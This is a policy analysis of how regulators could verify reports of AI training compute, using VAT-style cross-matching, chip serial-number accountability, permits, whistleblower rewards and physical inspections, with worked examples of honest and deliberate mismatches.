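A safe harbour would cost the government very little, but it is worth only as much to a company as the liability it removes. Avellar and Grunewald explain that chip sellers have to investigate warning signs of diversion. A seller that sees no such signs has little to fear from what a reseller does, so it has little reason to want protection. A badly drafted safe harbour could also make things worse by rewarding the company with the most paperwork.

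### Deductions, permits and taxes

An American developer that pays $20 million for compute can normally deduct it, which saves $4.2 million at the 21% federal corporate tax rate. If Congress allowed the deduction only when the provider had reported the same sale, the developer would want the provider to report all $20 million. The provider would save $4.2 million by hiding the revenue, but the developer would lose the same amount, so they would have no combined tax saving to split. This rule would closely resemble a VAT, and it wouldn't require a new tax.

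However, a developer that makes no taxable profit has little immediate use for a deduction. A deduction measured in dollars also provides little information about computation, since the companies could report the correct price but too few chip-hours. A more generous deduction would reward fake invoices. If every dollar of compute reduced taxable income by $1.50, the developer would save 31.5 cents in tax on each dollar it reported and the provider would pay 21 cents, so they could share 10.5 cents for every dollar of compute they invented.

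Tradable permits put a price on compute directly. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph proposes capping the compute available for high-stakes training runs and requiring developers to hold tradable permits for each run. Independent evaluations would set a risk multiplier, so a run that required 800 permits from a careful developer might require 1,500 from a careless one. Developers would therefore need fewer permits if they reported less compute or had a lenient evaluator. Christoph proposes random audits and escalating penalties to deter cheating, but acknowledges that developers might split up workloads to stay below the thresholds.

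The cap in *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) applies to inference but not to training, to avoid harming research. This gives developers a reason to describe inference as training, while rules that apply above a training threshold give them a reason to describe training as inference. A developer subject to both would face some burden whichever label it chose. That is attractive, although the two burdens would rarely be equal, and a developer could still try to invent a third category.

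*AI Cap-and-Trade* also describes credit programmes, which give companies a baseline but set no limit on the total. If regulators based each company's baseline on its past use, companies would want to exaggerate that use and then claim credit for an imaginary reduction.

Governments could also require permits before anyone builds computing capacity. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) discusses a scenario by Larsen and colleagues in which countries cap the production of compute and robots, auction permits to build them, and distribute the proceeds to citizens. Selling permits in advance makes evasion harder than taxing what a company already owns, particularly if governments closely monitor the zones where building is allowed. A chip maker could refuse to ship chips without a permit. But the permits would need protection from fraud, since fraudsters used tradable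 carbon permits for missing trader fraud.

A compute tax with credits would copy VAT most directly. Suppose the tax is 10 cents per chip-hour and a provider rents a developer ten million chip-hours. The provider owes $1 million, which the developer can subtract from a token tax on its own sales. If the provider reports only six million chip-hours, it saves $400,000 and the developer loses $400,000 of credit. The credit is in dollars, so nobody has to convert chip-hours into tokens to calculate it.

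This would mean dropping the exemption for sales between businesses, which is central to the token tax that Irwin and colleagues propose and is meant to avoid discouraging investment in AI. It would also mean finding a way to handle developers that build up large credits while they spend years training a model before selling any tokens. Refunding these credits in cash could attract the kind of fraud that Pakistan's exporters committed. If developers had to wait for the money, those that needed it urgently might prefer untaxed compute.

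Irwin and colleagues rely on audits rather than credits. If the cloud provider's logs weren't enough to determine the token count, the developer would pay a standard amount based on average use of that type of model, and auditors would inspect its internal systems only as a last resort. Token counts are easy to manipulate because a developer can divide the same text into tokens in several valid ways, or generate reasoning tokens that the user never sees. A standard charge would limit the gains from undercounting, but a developer whose models use far more tokens than average would want the logs to be inconclusive, because the standard charge would be lower than the charge for its actual use.

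They prefer taxing tokens to taxing FLOP partly because a developer that halved the computation behind an answer would also halve its FLOP tax, even though the answer was just as useful. That might matter to a finance ministry, but a regulator trying to measure computation would want the figure to fall when computation does.

### Making sellers account for their chips

Governments could make each seller responsible for a chip until a buyer signs for it by serial number. A seller that shipped 1,000 chips but had receipts for only 950 would owe a charge on the other 50, so it would want a receipt for every chip. The buyer would refuse to sign for chips it hadn't received, because signing would make it responsible for them. To pass that responsibility on, it would need receipts from its own customers.

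This reverses VAT, in which the buyer demands a document from the seller, but has much the same effect. It also grows with every missing chip and measures hardware rather than dollars. Of the substitutes considered here, it seems the most promising for the links in the supply chain where chips are sold. The credit-based compute tax seems better suited to rented chip-hours.

US export controls already make foreign resellers liable too, because "the law follows the goods", according to US government guidance quoted by Avellar and Grunewald. But American officials may need access to a foreign company's records to prove a violation. Avellar and Grunewald propose a central registry of chip serial numbers and owners. Combined with liability for gaps in its records, the registry would let BIS ask the last recorded owner where a chip went without first showing what that owner knew.

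The charge would have to be large. In the deal described earlier, chips that cost about $25,000 each sold for roughly $51,500, so a smuggler could pay a charge of $10,000 per missing chip and still profit. A seller might also get receipts from a shell company that has no assets to pay the charge. This is the reverse of an invoice mill, which supplies false invoices to buyers. Regulators could respond by letting responsibility for chips pass only to buyers with a deposit, insurance or an established data centre, but honest newcomers would then find it harder to buy chips.

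Owners could also claim that missing chips had broken. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre. The centre replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, an owner of 100,000 chips would replace about 450 a year. A claim of 5,000 would look suspicious, but a few dozen false claims on top of the 450 would not, so the regulator might ask for the broken chips.

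### Giving someone a reason to talk

Leniency instead makes it risky to trust a partner in misreporting. Competition authorities have long let the first cartel member to confess escape a fine. In the worked case, the developer might pay the provider $7 million for its silence. The provider might well confess if it could keep that money and escape its own penalty. The developer would therefore want to pay in instalments, which is easy for companies that already do business every month. Leniency should therefore work better between companies that rarely deal with each other than between a developer and its main provider.

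Kleven, Kreiner and Saez describe a stronger version for employees. The government would randomly pick one of the people who came forward, forgive that person's evaded tax and fine, and pay them a small share of what the others owed. In theory, this breaks any agreement between two or more people to evade tax. The economists knew of no tax agency that had tried it, and they doubted it would work as well in practice, because people who inform on colleagues can lose their jobs and some of their friends.

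Whistleblower rewards have to be large enough to cover those losses. The IRS pays 15% to 30% of the money it recovers when a tip exposes evasion of more than $2 million. In the model, a conspiracy collapses once the reward exceeds the smallest share any member gets. A group of seven can't give every member 15%, so a 15% reward should stop groups of seven or more, and a 30% reward should stop groups of four or more. Real groups could be somewhat larger because the model leaves out the loss of a job.

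A reward can also be too high. If the fine is half the evaded tax and the government pays informants more than a third of everything it collects, the members of a group could evade tax, report themselves together and make a profit. That limit doesn't apply directly to AI, where an unreported training run produces no unpaid tax to share. The government would have to pay a share of the fine or a fixed sum, and employees might exaggerate what their company left out to qualify for the reward. The government could reduce this problem by paying only for records an auditor can verify.

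### When the seller owns part of the buyer

Some cloud providers have invested heavily in the developers that rent from them. *What Regulators Should Do About The AI Industry's Hidden Financial Loop* (Lee, 2026) describes how Microsoft committed $13 billion to OpenAI, reportedly including a large amount of Microsoft cloud credit. OpenAI spent the credit on training, and Microsoft recorded the usage as revenue. A January 2025 report by the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition and consumer agency, found similar patterns in Google's and Amazon's partnerships with Anthropic. Nvidia has invested in companies such as CoreWeave, which use the money to buy Nvidia chips.

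A shareholding makes an agreement to stay silent easier to reach, though it doesn't change the total gain from silence. In the worked case without a reporting benefit, the provider gained $5 million and expected to lose $10 million. If it owned 30% of the developer, its share of the developer's expected $10 million profit would reduce its shortfall from $5 million to $2 million. The developer could cover the rest by offering the provider a favourable price in the next funding round, which an outsider would find very hard to recognise as a bribe.

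Cross-investment also weakens any substitute that relies on opposing interests. Suppose a signed receipt would move $10 million of liability from the provider to the developer. An unconnected provider would gain $10 million by getting the signature. A provider that owned 30% of the developer would gain only $7 million, because it would bear $3 million of the developer's loss. That is still a strong incentive, so a minority stake need not make the two reports worthless. A provider that owned the whole developer would gain nothing, and the reports would be no more reliable than those of a company that supplies itself.

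Lee worries that these arrangements make demand for compute look larger than it is, because providers are partly funding their own customers. This criticism applies less to compute figures than to financial ones, because a training run paid for with credits uses the same number of chip-hours as one paid for in cash. But credits make prices unreliable, so a regulator's estimate of chip-hours could be badly wrong if it were based on the bill.

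The need to impress investors may discourage cloud providers from underreporting usage. A provider gains from telling shareholders that its AI revenue is growing quickly. It would then be awkward to tell a regulator that its largest AI customer barely used its chips. A regulator could find the contradiction by comparing the two statements, even if the provider's and developer's reports matched. The companies could attribute some differences to prices or accounting periods, but they probably couldn't explain why half the usage was missing.

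Lee proposes that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, require cloud providers to publish the share of their cloud revenue that comes from companies in which they hold shares, debt or convertible instruments. This would show how common the problem is. An AI regulator would also need the customers' names to decide which pairs of reports to trust less.

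### Cost, new entrants and concentrated power

All these schemes would require companies to produce records and officials to check them. Irwin and colleagues expect the administrative cost of a token tax to be significant but small next to the tax revenue governments could lose to automation. They don't estimate either figure. Heim and colleagues point out that governments have long given similar duties to banks and airlines. Their scheme would cover only providers with large AI facilities and customers whose workloads cost at least tens of millions of dollars. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* similarly notes that only a few companies can carry out the largest training runs, and only once or twice a year.

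These replies are convincing for the largest training runs but not for every substitute. Making chip sellers account for each serial number would affect many small resellers, who are also the most likely to lose track of chips. BIS would also have to do more. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even the $450 million the administration requested for the agency in fiscal 2027 would fully close its resource gap, and they suggest accrediting private auditors. The inspected companies might then choose and pay their own inspectors, which is a familiar problem in financial auditing.

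Matching can also change whom companies trade with. *Value Added Tax Evasion, Auditing and Transactions Matching*, a theoretical paper, concludes that enough cross-matching can produce truthful VAT reports even where audits alone can't, but that it distorts purchases and sales. If a cloud provider's next shipment depended on matching reports, it might buy from an established supplier rather than a new one with untested software.

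Regulators could exempt small companies, as Irwin and colleagues would do for the token tax, but that gives companies a reason to stay small or split up. Whistleblower rewards can have the same effect. In the model of Kleven, Kreiner and Saez, some firms stay inefficiently small because a larger workforce would make evasion impossible. The economists also note that firms can hand work to small subcontractors that keep fewer records. A developer could similarly buy compute through a small reseller, so any exemption should depend on the size of the buyer as well as the seller.

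Heim and colleagues expect only a limited effect on competition because their scheme applies to very large workloads. That seems reasonable for record-keeping, but chip access and permit auctions are more worrying because established companies have the most money and the longest compliance records. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* acknowledges that auctioning permits would spread the proceeds but leave a narrow group of owners in control of the compute. A regulator could reserve some permits for newcomers, but it would then have to stop large companies from setting up new firms to obtain them.

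Companies might also leave. Irwin and colleagues cite evidence that innovative firms tend to move to places with lower taxes, and note that the United States threatened tariffs against countries that taxed its digital companies. They hope a coalition of countries could resist such pressure. Limits on chip access are harder to escape by moving, because a developer in another country still needs chips from the same few manufacturers. This dependence would also give whichever government controlled chip access a lot of power over other countries' AI industries.

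Cloud providers would gain power too. Some of them build models that compete with their customers' models, and if they had to report on a rival's training runs, they could learn when its next product was coming. Heim and colleagues would limit the information to the type of workload and the amount of computation, with no access to code or data. But a competitor may want exactly those two facts, and the provider already has much of this information in its billing records. A reporting law could at least forbid the provider's own model developers from seeing it. The law should also let a company challenge a mismatch before losing access to chips, since otherwise a provider could shut down a rival by filing the wrong number.

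## Can two reports of the same compute be made to match?

A cloud provider and a developer that both want to report accurately can still file very different figures. With VAT, the buyer and seller both record the price stated on the invoice. But companies can report the same compute in chips, chip-hours, FLOP, energy or tokens, and each tends to record whatever it needs for its own business.

| Unit | Who usually knows it | Why two honest figures can differ |
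|---|---|---|
| Chips | Provider and developer | One product may contain two processors |
| Chip-hours | Provider, from billing; developer, from job records | Reserved hours or hours in use |
| FLOP | Nobody directly; both calculate it | Different assumptions about how hard the chips worked |
| Energy | Data-centre operator | The chips alone or the whole building |
| Tokens | The model's operator, which tells the customer | The customer can't see all of them |

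Even the simplest units need definitions. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of the computing behind Olmo 3, a family of open language models. Olmo 3's developers generated training data on AMD's MI250X, a chip that contains two processors. The paper counts each processor separately, which gives 4.87 million hours. A supplier that counted whole chips would have reported half as many for the same work. The paper also multiplies the power drawn by the Nvidia chips by 2.088 to allow for the rest of the servers and the building, so a developer that reported only the chips' energy could easily give a figure half the data centre's.

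Chips and chip-hours aren't interchangeable either. A customer that rents 700 H100s for a year uses as many chip-hours as one that rents 8,400 for a month, but only the 8,400-chip rental exceeds the capacity threshold in BIS's November rule.

### From chip-hours to FLOP

Thresholds for training use FLOP, which no meter records. In the provisioning audits that Avellar and Grunewald propose, a cloud provider would calculate each customer's total from its allocation logs and billing records:

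Compute (FLOP) = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

The peak is the most operations one chip can perform in a second, and utilisation is the share of that peak the chip achieves. The provider would add up each customer's jobs, check the total against the chip-hours it billed, and report twice a year. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give developers the same formula for estimating training compute.

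A provider can count chips and seconds from its own records but may be unable to measure utilisation. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that it could then assume a standard utilisation rate or work from power consumption. With a standard rate, the FLOP figure is just billed chip-hours multiplied by a constant, so it adds nothing to the check.

Power consumption is more informative and can lead to a very different estimate. During one stage of Olmo 3's training, some chips generated attempts at problems while others used the results to update the model. The chips generating attempts drew about 600 watts each. Those updating the model drew 130 to 220 watts and spent about 75% of their time waiting, so they can't have averaged more than 25% utilisation. An auditor who assumed 40% for every chip would have considerably overstated the work done by the chips updating the model.

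The peak rate also depends on the number format. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or twice as many 8-bit ones. The European Commission counts all operations equally, regardless of format, so a provider that doesn't know which format its customer used could misestimate the compute by a factor of two. BIS's TPP avoids this by multiplying speed by bit length, but it measures a chip's capacity rather than the work done.

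The Commission asks only that developers' estimates be accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. If the true figure is 10, acceptable reports could range from 7.7 to 14.3. A regulator that matched two companies' FLOP figures for the same compute would therefore have to accept one being almost double the other.

### One rental with two honest totals

Suppose a developer rents 4,000 H100s for 90 days. The provider bills 8.64 million chip-hours, applies the chip's 16-bit peak and a utilisation of 40%, and reports 1.23 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer reports only the compute used to train the model it released. Assume that the chips do achieve 40% whenever they are running a job, so the two reports do not differ over the utilisation of busy chips.

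| What the total includes | Chip-hours, millions | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the provider billed | 8.64 | 1.23 × 10²⁵ |
| Without reserved chips that had no job | 8.00 | 1.14 × 10²⁵ |
| Also without experiments and failed runs | 1.44 | 2.05 × 10²⁴ |
| Also without repeated calculations | 1.44 | 1.54 × 10²⁴ |

The provider's figure is eight times the developer's, although neither company has lied. The provider's figure is above the EU's 10²⁵ threshold, while the developer's is far below it.

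A small part of the gap comes from idle capacity, which a developer pays for whether or not it has a job to run. In a similar VAT case, described in Bloomberg Government's *When Billing Systems and VAT Collide, Tax Teams Face Challenges* (2026), Air France-KLM argued that it owed no VAT on tickets that passengers never used. The EU's Court of Justice disagreed, because the airline had sold the right to travel. By the same reasoning, the provider has sold the idle chip-hours, although the chips computed nothing.

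Most of the gap comes from experiments and failed runs. The 82% share in the example is close to Olmo 3's. Its developers used 8.34 million H100-hours in total, with 1.49 million for the final training runs and the rest for tests, comparisons of different settings, and failed runs.

Repeated calculations account for the last step. Training has a forward pass, in which the model makes predictions, and a backward pass, which works out how to improve them. According to *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022), the backward pass takes twice as much computation as the forward pass. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results from the forward pass and calculate them again later. If they repeat the whole forward pass, the chips do four units of work instead of three, so a run declared as 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 1.33 × 10²⁵. Repeating only part of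 it adds less. In an illustration from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the chips perform 1.5 × 10²⁵, which would require repeating more than one full forward pass.

A developer can easily leave this work out by accident. The Commission also lets developers estimate training compute for many language models as 6 × parameters × training tokens, which gives the operations the training needed in theory. An outside observer could more easily measure how hard the chips were working, and that measure includes the repetitions.

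### Which compute should count

The Commission's guidelines, which the developer in the example has followed, allow it to leave out recomputation. They also allow it to leave out compute that improved the model only through lessons people learned from it, which would cover most experiments. But the developer must count the compute it used to generate synthetic training data, including data it discarded, unless the data is publicly accessible. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it counts the compute for all 100. Publishing a dataset can therefore change a model's official training compute even though the amount of compute actually used stays the same.

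In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) would count nearly everything a developer spends on a project, including recomputation and abandoned versions, because they worry that developers would otherwise move work into exempt categories. Their example is the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, whose reported development cost of less than $6 million left out the cost of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model that helped to train V3. The Commission's guidelines also let developers leave out the training of such a "parent" model.

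Under the broader rule, the developer in the example would report 8 million chip-hours and 1.14 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 7% below the provider's figure. The two reports would almost match, even though neither company had changed what it did.

Casper and colleagues exempt resources that others have released openly, such as a free model that a developer builds on. The provider never supplied the compute behind those resources, so leaving it out creates no mismatch. They also exempt work done solely to reduce risks to society, which does run on the provider's chips. If 5% of the developer's hours went on such work, the provider could not tell from its bill which hours to leave out.

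A regulator can't correct for experiments with a standard ratio, because the share of compute that goes to final training runs varies too much between developers. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) found that training the final versions of Moshi, a speech model, took less than 4% of the project's compute, while debugging and failed runs took almost 14%. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that final runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. They estimate 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies.

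These estimates measure different things. Denain and Wu measured spending, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending. Still, a provider's bill for ten million chip-hours could be consistent with a final run of 400,000 chip-hours or one of more than two million.

The broad count is better for matching, but it is a worse guide to how capable a single model is, because a company that made many failed attempts would appear to have built a larger model than it did. A regulator could use both. The developer would start with the chip-hours on its bill and list what it subtracts, similar to the itemised reports that Casper and colleagues propose. The regulator would match the starting figure with the provider's and apply any training threshold to the figure left after the subtractions.

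But the provider's report would verify only the starting figure. A developer could overstate its experiments to make its final run look smaller, much as Ecuadorian firms accepted the tax authority's revenue figure and then reported higher costs. The regulator would still need job records to check what the developer subtracted.

### Invoices that arrive at the wrong time

Billing can create mismatches even when both companies count the same chip-hours. Suppose a developer commits to 500,000 chip-hours a month but uses 700,000, and the provider bills the extra 2.4 million at the end of the year. A provider reporting from its invoices would show 500,000 chip-hours a month through November and 2.9 million in December. A developer reporting from its job records would show 700,000 every month. The two reports would differ in all twelve months, although both would total 8.4 million for the year.

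Prepaid credits cause similar trouble, because customers may pay for them months before using them, and some expire unused. Bloomberg Government's *Usage-Based Billing VAT Issues Mean Tax Teams Must Engage Early* (2026) adds that providers often correct usage logs later, and that some systems delete or rewrite the old entries. With a free allowance, the log can show 100 terabytes and the invoice 90. Reports should therefore cover the period when the customer used the chips, whatever the invoice date, and show free and discounted usage separately.

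### Purpose and tokens

Matching chip-hours doesn't show what the chips were used for, since a provider often can't see the purpose of a customer's work. If the regulator asked both companies to report the purpose, the provider would probably repeat what the customer had told it, so the two answers would match but come from the same source.

Token counts have the same weakness. Ansari found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon all give customers a usage record with each request, including a count of the reasoning tokens a model produces before it answers. A business customer could add up these records and report the total, but it would match the operator's total because both would rely on the operator's count. The customer could recount the text it can see, but not reasoning that the operator hides. Comparing the two reports could still reveal an operator that gave its customers one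 figure and the regulator another.

Customers cannot convert tokens into compute either. Llopis-Garcia (2026) reports in *Accounting for Purchased Artificial Intelligence Inference in Corporate Greenhouse Gas Inventories* that their bills may show tokens, messages, user accounts or only money, and that no major provider publishes its energy use per token. Llopis-Garcia estimates that emissions for the same number of tokens vary twelvefold between classes of model, and that running a mid-sized model less efficiently could raise them by a factor of 2.8. A regulator should therefore match tokens only with tokens, and use any conversion to chip-hours as a rough check on whether the token and chip-hour figures are plausible together.

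### Honest mismatches in VAT returns

Buyers' and sellers' VAT reports often don't match, even though both are in money. Uganda requires firms to report every month how much they bought from and sold to each VAT-registered partner. *Strategic or Confused Firms?* (Almunia, Hjort and colleagues, 2021) found that sellers and buyers reported different amounts 79% of the time.

In Uganda, an estimated three quarters of firms misreported to their own advantage on their VAT returns. The other quarter systematically misreported their sales and purchases in ways that raised their own tax bills. Many firms declared imports at customs but left them off their VAT returns, giving up credits they could have claimed. Firms that overpay are more likely to be confused than dishonest, although some may have left out purchases to conceal sales to consumers, which no buyer reports. Overall, misreporting by one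 side of a transaction cost Uganda about $384 million in revenue between 2013 and 2016, so a regulator can't dismiss mismatches as bookkeeping errors.

*An Analysis of Discrepancies in Taxpayers' VAT Declarations in Rwanda* (Mascagni, Mukama and Santoro, 2019) found that the buyer and seller reported the same VAT amount in only 18% of cases. Buyers' reports matched records from sellers' electronic billing machines in 40% of cases. Most of the discrepancies arose because one of the firms hadn't reported the transaction. *Focus group discussion on the VAT system in Rwanda*, from ICTD, the research centre that published the study, lists evasion, poor record-keeping and lack of knowledge as possible causes, but says it was unclear which was responsible.

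Large cloud providers and developers should do much better than this, because they have professional accountants and their systems log usage automatically. But Rwanda's machines also recorded sales automatically, and most of the buyers' reports still didn't match those records. The Ugandan and Rwandan firms also had an easier task, since they were reporting amounts of money, while cloud providers and developers would have to agree on how to measure compute.

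### How many alarms would be false

Suppose a regulator receives 10,000 pairs of reports, and in 100 of them (1%) at least one company has deliberately misreported. Suppose also that matching flags 90 of those 100 pairs, along with 5% of the 9,900 honest pairs, which is 495 false alarms. The regulator then has 585 flags to investigate, and only 90 of them, or about 15%, involve deliberate misreporting.

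| Honest pairs that mismatch | False alarms | Real cases flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 90 | 48% |
| 5% | 495 | 90 | 15% |
| 79%, Uganda's overall rate | 7,821 | 90 | 1% |

Clearer definitions would help more than a more sensitive test. If the regulator caught all 100 false pairs instead of 90, the share of flags that identify false pairs would rise only from 15% to 17%. If clearer definitions cut honest mismatches from 5% to 1%, that share would rise to 48%. These figures exclude joint omissions, because when neither company reports, there is no pair to count among the 10,000.

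The percentages for compute reports are assumptions, because no regulator has collected enough paired reports to measure them. A trial with a few willing providers and customers could measure the rate of honest mismatches before any penalties applied, though volunteers would probably keep better records than the average company.

### A minimum specification

| Requirement | What it would mean for rented compute |
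|---|---|
| Shared identifiers | Both companies give the same contract number, data centre and chip model, and name the customer's ultimate parent |
| One unit | Both report chip-hours by month of use, with reserved and used hours on separate lines, and the largest number of chips rented at once |
| Tolerance | The regulator ignores differences below a small percentage and a fixed number of chip-hours |
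| Correction period | Companies have a month to correct errors, and the original figures stay on file |
| Confidentiality | Each company sees only its own report; the regulator keeps the details of experiments and training runs |
| Staff | Officials have enough time to investigate the flags and the authority to demand records |

Shared contract numbers would let the regulator see at once when one company had filed and the other hadn't, which was the most common problem in Rwanda. Chip-hours are the best unit for matching because both companies already record them. The regulator could then convert them to FLOP itself, using the same assumptions for everyone.

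A percentage tolerance alone would be dangerous if applied to the largest customers. A customer that rented 100,000 H100s for a year would use 876 million chip-hours, and a 5% tolerance would let it hide 43.8 million of them. At 40% utilisation, that is enough for about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, six times the EU's threshold. For the developer with 4,000 chips, the same tolerance would cover about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. The fixed limit should therefore override the percentage for large customers.

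During the correction period, a company that learns its partner's figure can copy it, as some Ecuadorian firms did with the tax authority's. A regulator could instead name the contract and month in dispute and ask both companies to explain their own figures before showing either one the other's. Honest companies would need longer to find their mistakes, but the regulator would learn more from the answers.

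Reporting twice a year, as Avellar and Grunewald suggest, may also be too slow. The developer in the worked example could finish its 90-day rental and release the model before the regulator received either report. Quarterly or monthly reports would leave less time for this but would produce more mismatches, because there would be more period ends for them to occur around.

Confidentiality is easier for the matched figure than for the rest of the report, because the provider and developer both already know how many chip-hours they traded. The developer's list of experiments and training runs could reveal its plans, and the provider doesn't need to see it. There is a precedent in American export filings, which BIS, the customs service and the Census Bureau can read but the government doesn't publish. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could give accredited private auditors secure access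 to the relevant parts.

They also suggest that cloud providers share information with one another, as banks do to detect fraud, so that a customer can't hide a large amount of compute by splitting it among several providers. That would tell each provider how much business its rivals do with the customer. If the providers reported to the regulator instead, the regulator could add up the amounts without disclosing them.

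Staffing may be the hardest requirement to meet. At two working days per flag, 585 flags would take 1,170 days of work, or more than five officials working full-time for a year. At Uganda's mismatch rate, the regulator would need about 70 officials. Uganda's tax authority had both sides' reports, yet the mismatches persisted. An AI regulator could rank its flags by the number of unexplained chip-hours and start with the largest, much as Chile's tax authority did with VAT mismatches.

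Avellar and Grunewald describe BIS's budget as relatively small and its technology as outdated, and recommend that software make the initial comparisons and officials review the high-risk cases. Limiting the duty to very large rentals would help more. If 100 rentals were large enough to report each quarter, BIS would receive 400 pairs of reports a year. At the rates assumed earlier, about 23 of those pairs would be flagged. Even if each flag took ten working days to investigate, one or two officials could handle them all.

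## What can check compute that no outside company sells?

When a developer rents chips, its cloud provider also counts the chip-hours, but nobody outside Google counts them when it trains a model on chips it designed, in its own data centre. In that case, a regulator has to find an outsider who recorded something related, such as the number of chips made or the electricity used, or send someone to inspect the chips.

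### How much compute has no second report

| Situation | Example | What no independent company reports |
|---|---|---|
| A company designs chips and trains on them | Google and its TPU chips | The transfer of chips to the data centre, and their use |
| A developer owns its data centres | Meta | Chip-hours used |
| Related companies trade with each other | A cloud division and an AI lab with one parent | Chip-hours used |
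| A country doesn't share its reports | Huawei chips in China | Anything another government could compare |

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI compute. The share they supply to themselves is smaller, because they also rent chips out. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Together they had access to at least 2.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, about an eighth of the world total of around 22 million that the smuggling estimates imply.

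Epoch AI says it is quite unclear how the big owners divide their chips between cloud customers, their own AI labs, and products such as search and advertising, so the amount of compute without a second usage report is unknown. It could easily exceed what OpenAI and Anthropic rent, since Google's and Meta's labs presumably run mostly on their parents' chips.

Some companies both rent compute and own it. Meta rents from Google and CoreWeave, and a regulator could compare its reports of those rentals with theirs, but Meta could run any job it wanted to hide on its own machines. A parent company could have its cloud division invoice its AI lab, but the same managers would control both reports. Joint ownership can help, because outside investors have their own reasons to find out how many chips a data centre holds. Such investors co-own some of xAI's data centres and will co-own Meta's planned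 Hyperion site.

### Outsiders who still hold records

Even a company that supplies its own compute has to buy things from other companies. Broadcom, for example, supplies Google's TPUs, and Epoch AI uses Broadcom's revenue to estimate how many TPUs there are.

| Outsider | What it records | What a regulator could check | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip foundry | Wafers made for each designer | The designer's production figure | Who ends up with the chips |
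| Packaging company | Finished processors | The number of working chips | Who ends up with the chips |
| Memory supplier | Memory stacks shipped | An upper limit on finished chips | How many stacks are in storage |
| Builder | Power and cooling installed | How many chips a site could hold | How many it does hold |
| Electricity utility | Energy delivered | Roughly how hard the site ran | What the chips computed |
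| Lender | Chips pledged as collateral | The owner's chip count | Chips bought without a loan |

Suppose each chip needs eight memory stacks and the memory makers have shipped eight million. The packaging company can't have finished more than a million chips. If the designer reports only 900,000, someone should be holding 800,000 spare stacks, and an inspector can ask to see them.

Utilities and lenders are especially useful because their interests conflict with the data-centre owner's. A utility wants to bill for every kilowatt-hour and the owner wants to pay only for what it used, so both have a reason to check the meter. A lender loses money if the chips securing its loan don't exist. A company that wants to look small to a regulator may want to look large to its bank, and comparing what it tells each could reveal the discrepancy. These are inferences, since no AI rule yet collects records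 from lenders, builders or memory suppliers to check compute. Some data centres generate their own electricity, so the utility has no record of that power.

Foundries already report to BIS on certain chip designers, but a foundry can count its chips correctly and still be wrong about who they are for. Huawei allegedly obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

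### A balance of chips

A regulator could combine these records into one account for each chip model. Suppose factories make a million units of a new chip in its first year.

| Line | Chips | Who could report it |
|---|---|---|
| Produced | 1,000,000 | Foundry and packaging company |
| Unsold | 50,000 | Designer |
| Sold | 950,000 | Designer |
| Sold but not yet installed | 80,000 | Server builders and resellers |
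| Installed | 816,000 | Owners |
| Retired | 4,000 | Owners |
| Unexplained | 50,000 | Nobody |

The last line is the number of chips sold minus those installed, retired and not yet installed. A company that designs chips only for itself has no sales line, but the regulator can still compare the foundry's chip count with the company's.

Fifty thousand chips is only 5% of production, but it could be a serious gap. If they were H100s, gathered in one place and run at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, they would reach California's 10²⁶-operation threshold in about two months.

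The gap could also be a timing error. Factories in this example make about 83,000 chips a month, so misjudging the delay between sale and installation by one month would more than explain the 50,000-chip gap. Epoch AI notes that chip companies record revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, often a server assembler, and that installation can take weeks or months after the final delivery. Serial numbers would solve much of this problem, because the regulator would have a list of 50,000 specific chips to trace.

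The central ownership registry that Avellar and Grunewald propose would make such a list possible. They doubt it could cover every resale, because it would need cooperation from foreign resellers and governments. Even a perfect balance would give no information about use.

### What each physical check proves

Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of several ways to check on exported chips, in work that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) first published in August 2026. The table adds two kinds of evidence that they don't rate separately.

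| Check | What a good result proves | What it doesn't show | IAPS rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site serial-number inspection | These chips were here on this day | What they computed | High |
| Random return request | The owner could produce these chips quickly | What they computed | High |
| Delay-based location check | The chip is within a certain distance of a known server | Who is using it | High |
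| Remote video inspection | The camera showed these chips | Whether the picture was genuine | Medium |
| Export document check | The papers agree | Whether the goods match the papers | Low |
| Power data | The site used this much energy | Whether it trained a model | Not rated |
| Network records | Declared work fits the traffic in and out | What happens at other sites | Not rated |

The ratings are based on the researchers' judgement, not on tests, and "high" means that even a well-resourced, state-linked adversary would find a check difficult to evade. A high rating seems generous for delay-based checks, since Avellar and Grunewald themselves describe ways a capable adversary could distort them. On-site inspection deserves its rating only if inspectors do more than read labels, because inventory can be staged, as allegedly happened in the Super Micro case. Avellar and Grunewald recommend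 testing whether the equipment works and checking the identities of the staff who show inspectors around.

A return request is a simpler idea. BIS would pick chip serial numbers at random and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office. The deadline would make it hard to bring a chip back from another country in time. BIS could lend replacements from a reserve stock while it examined the originals.

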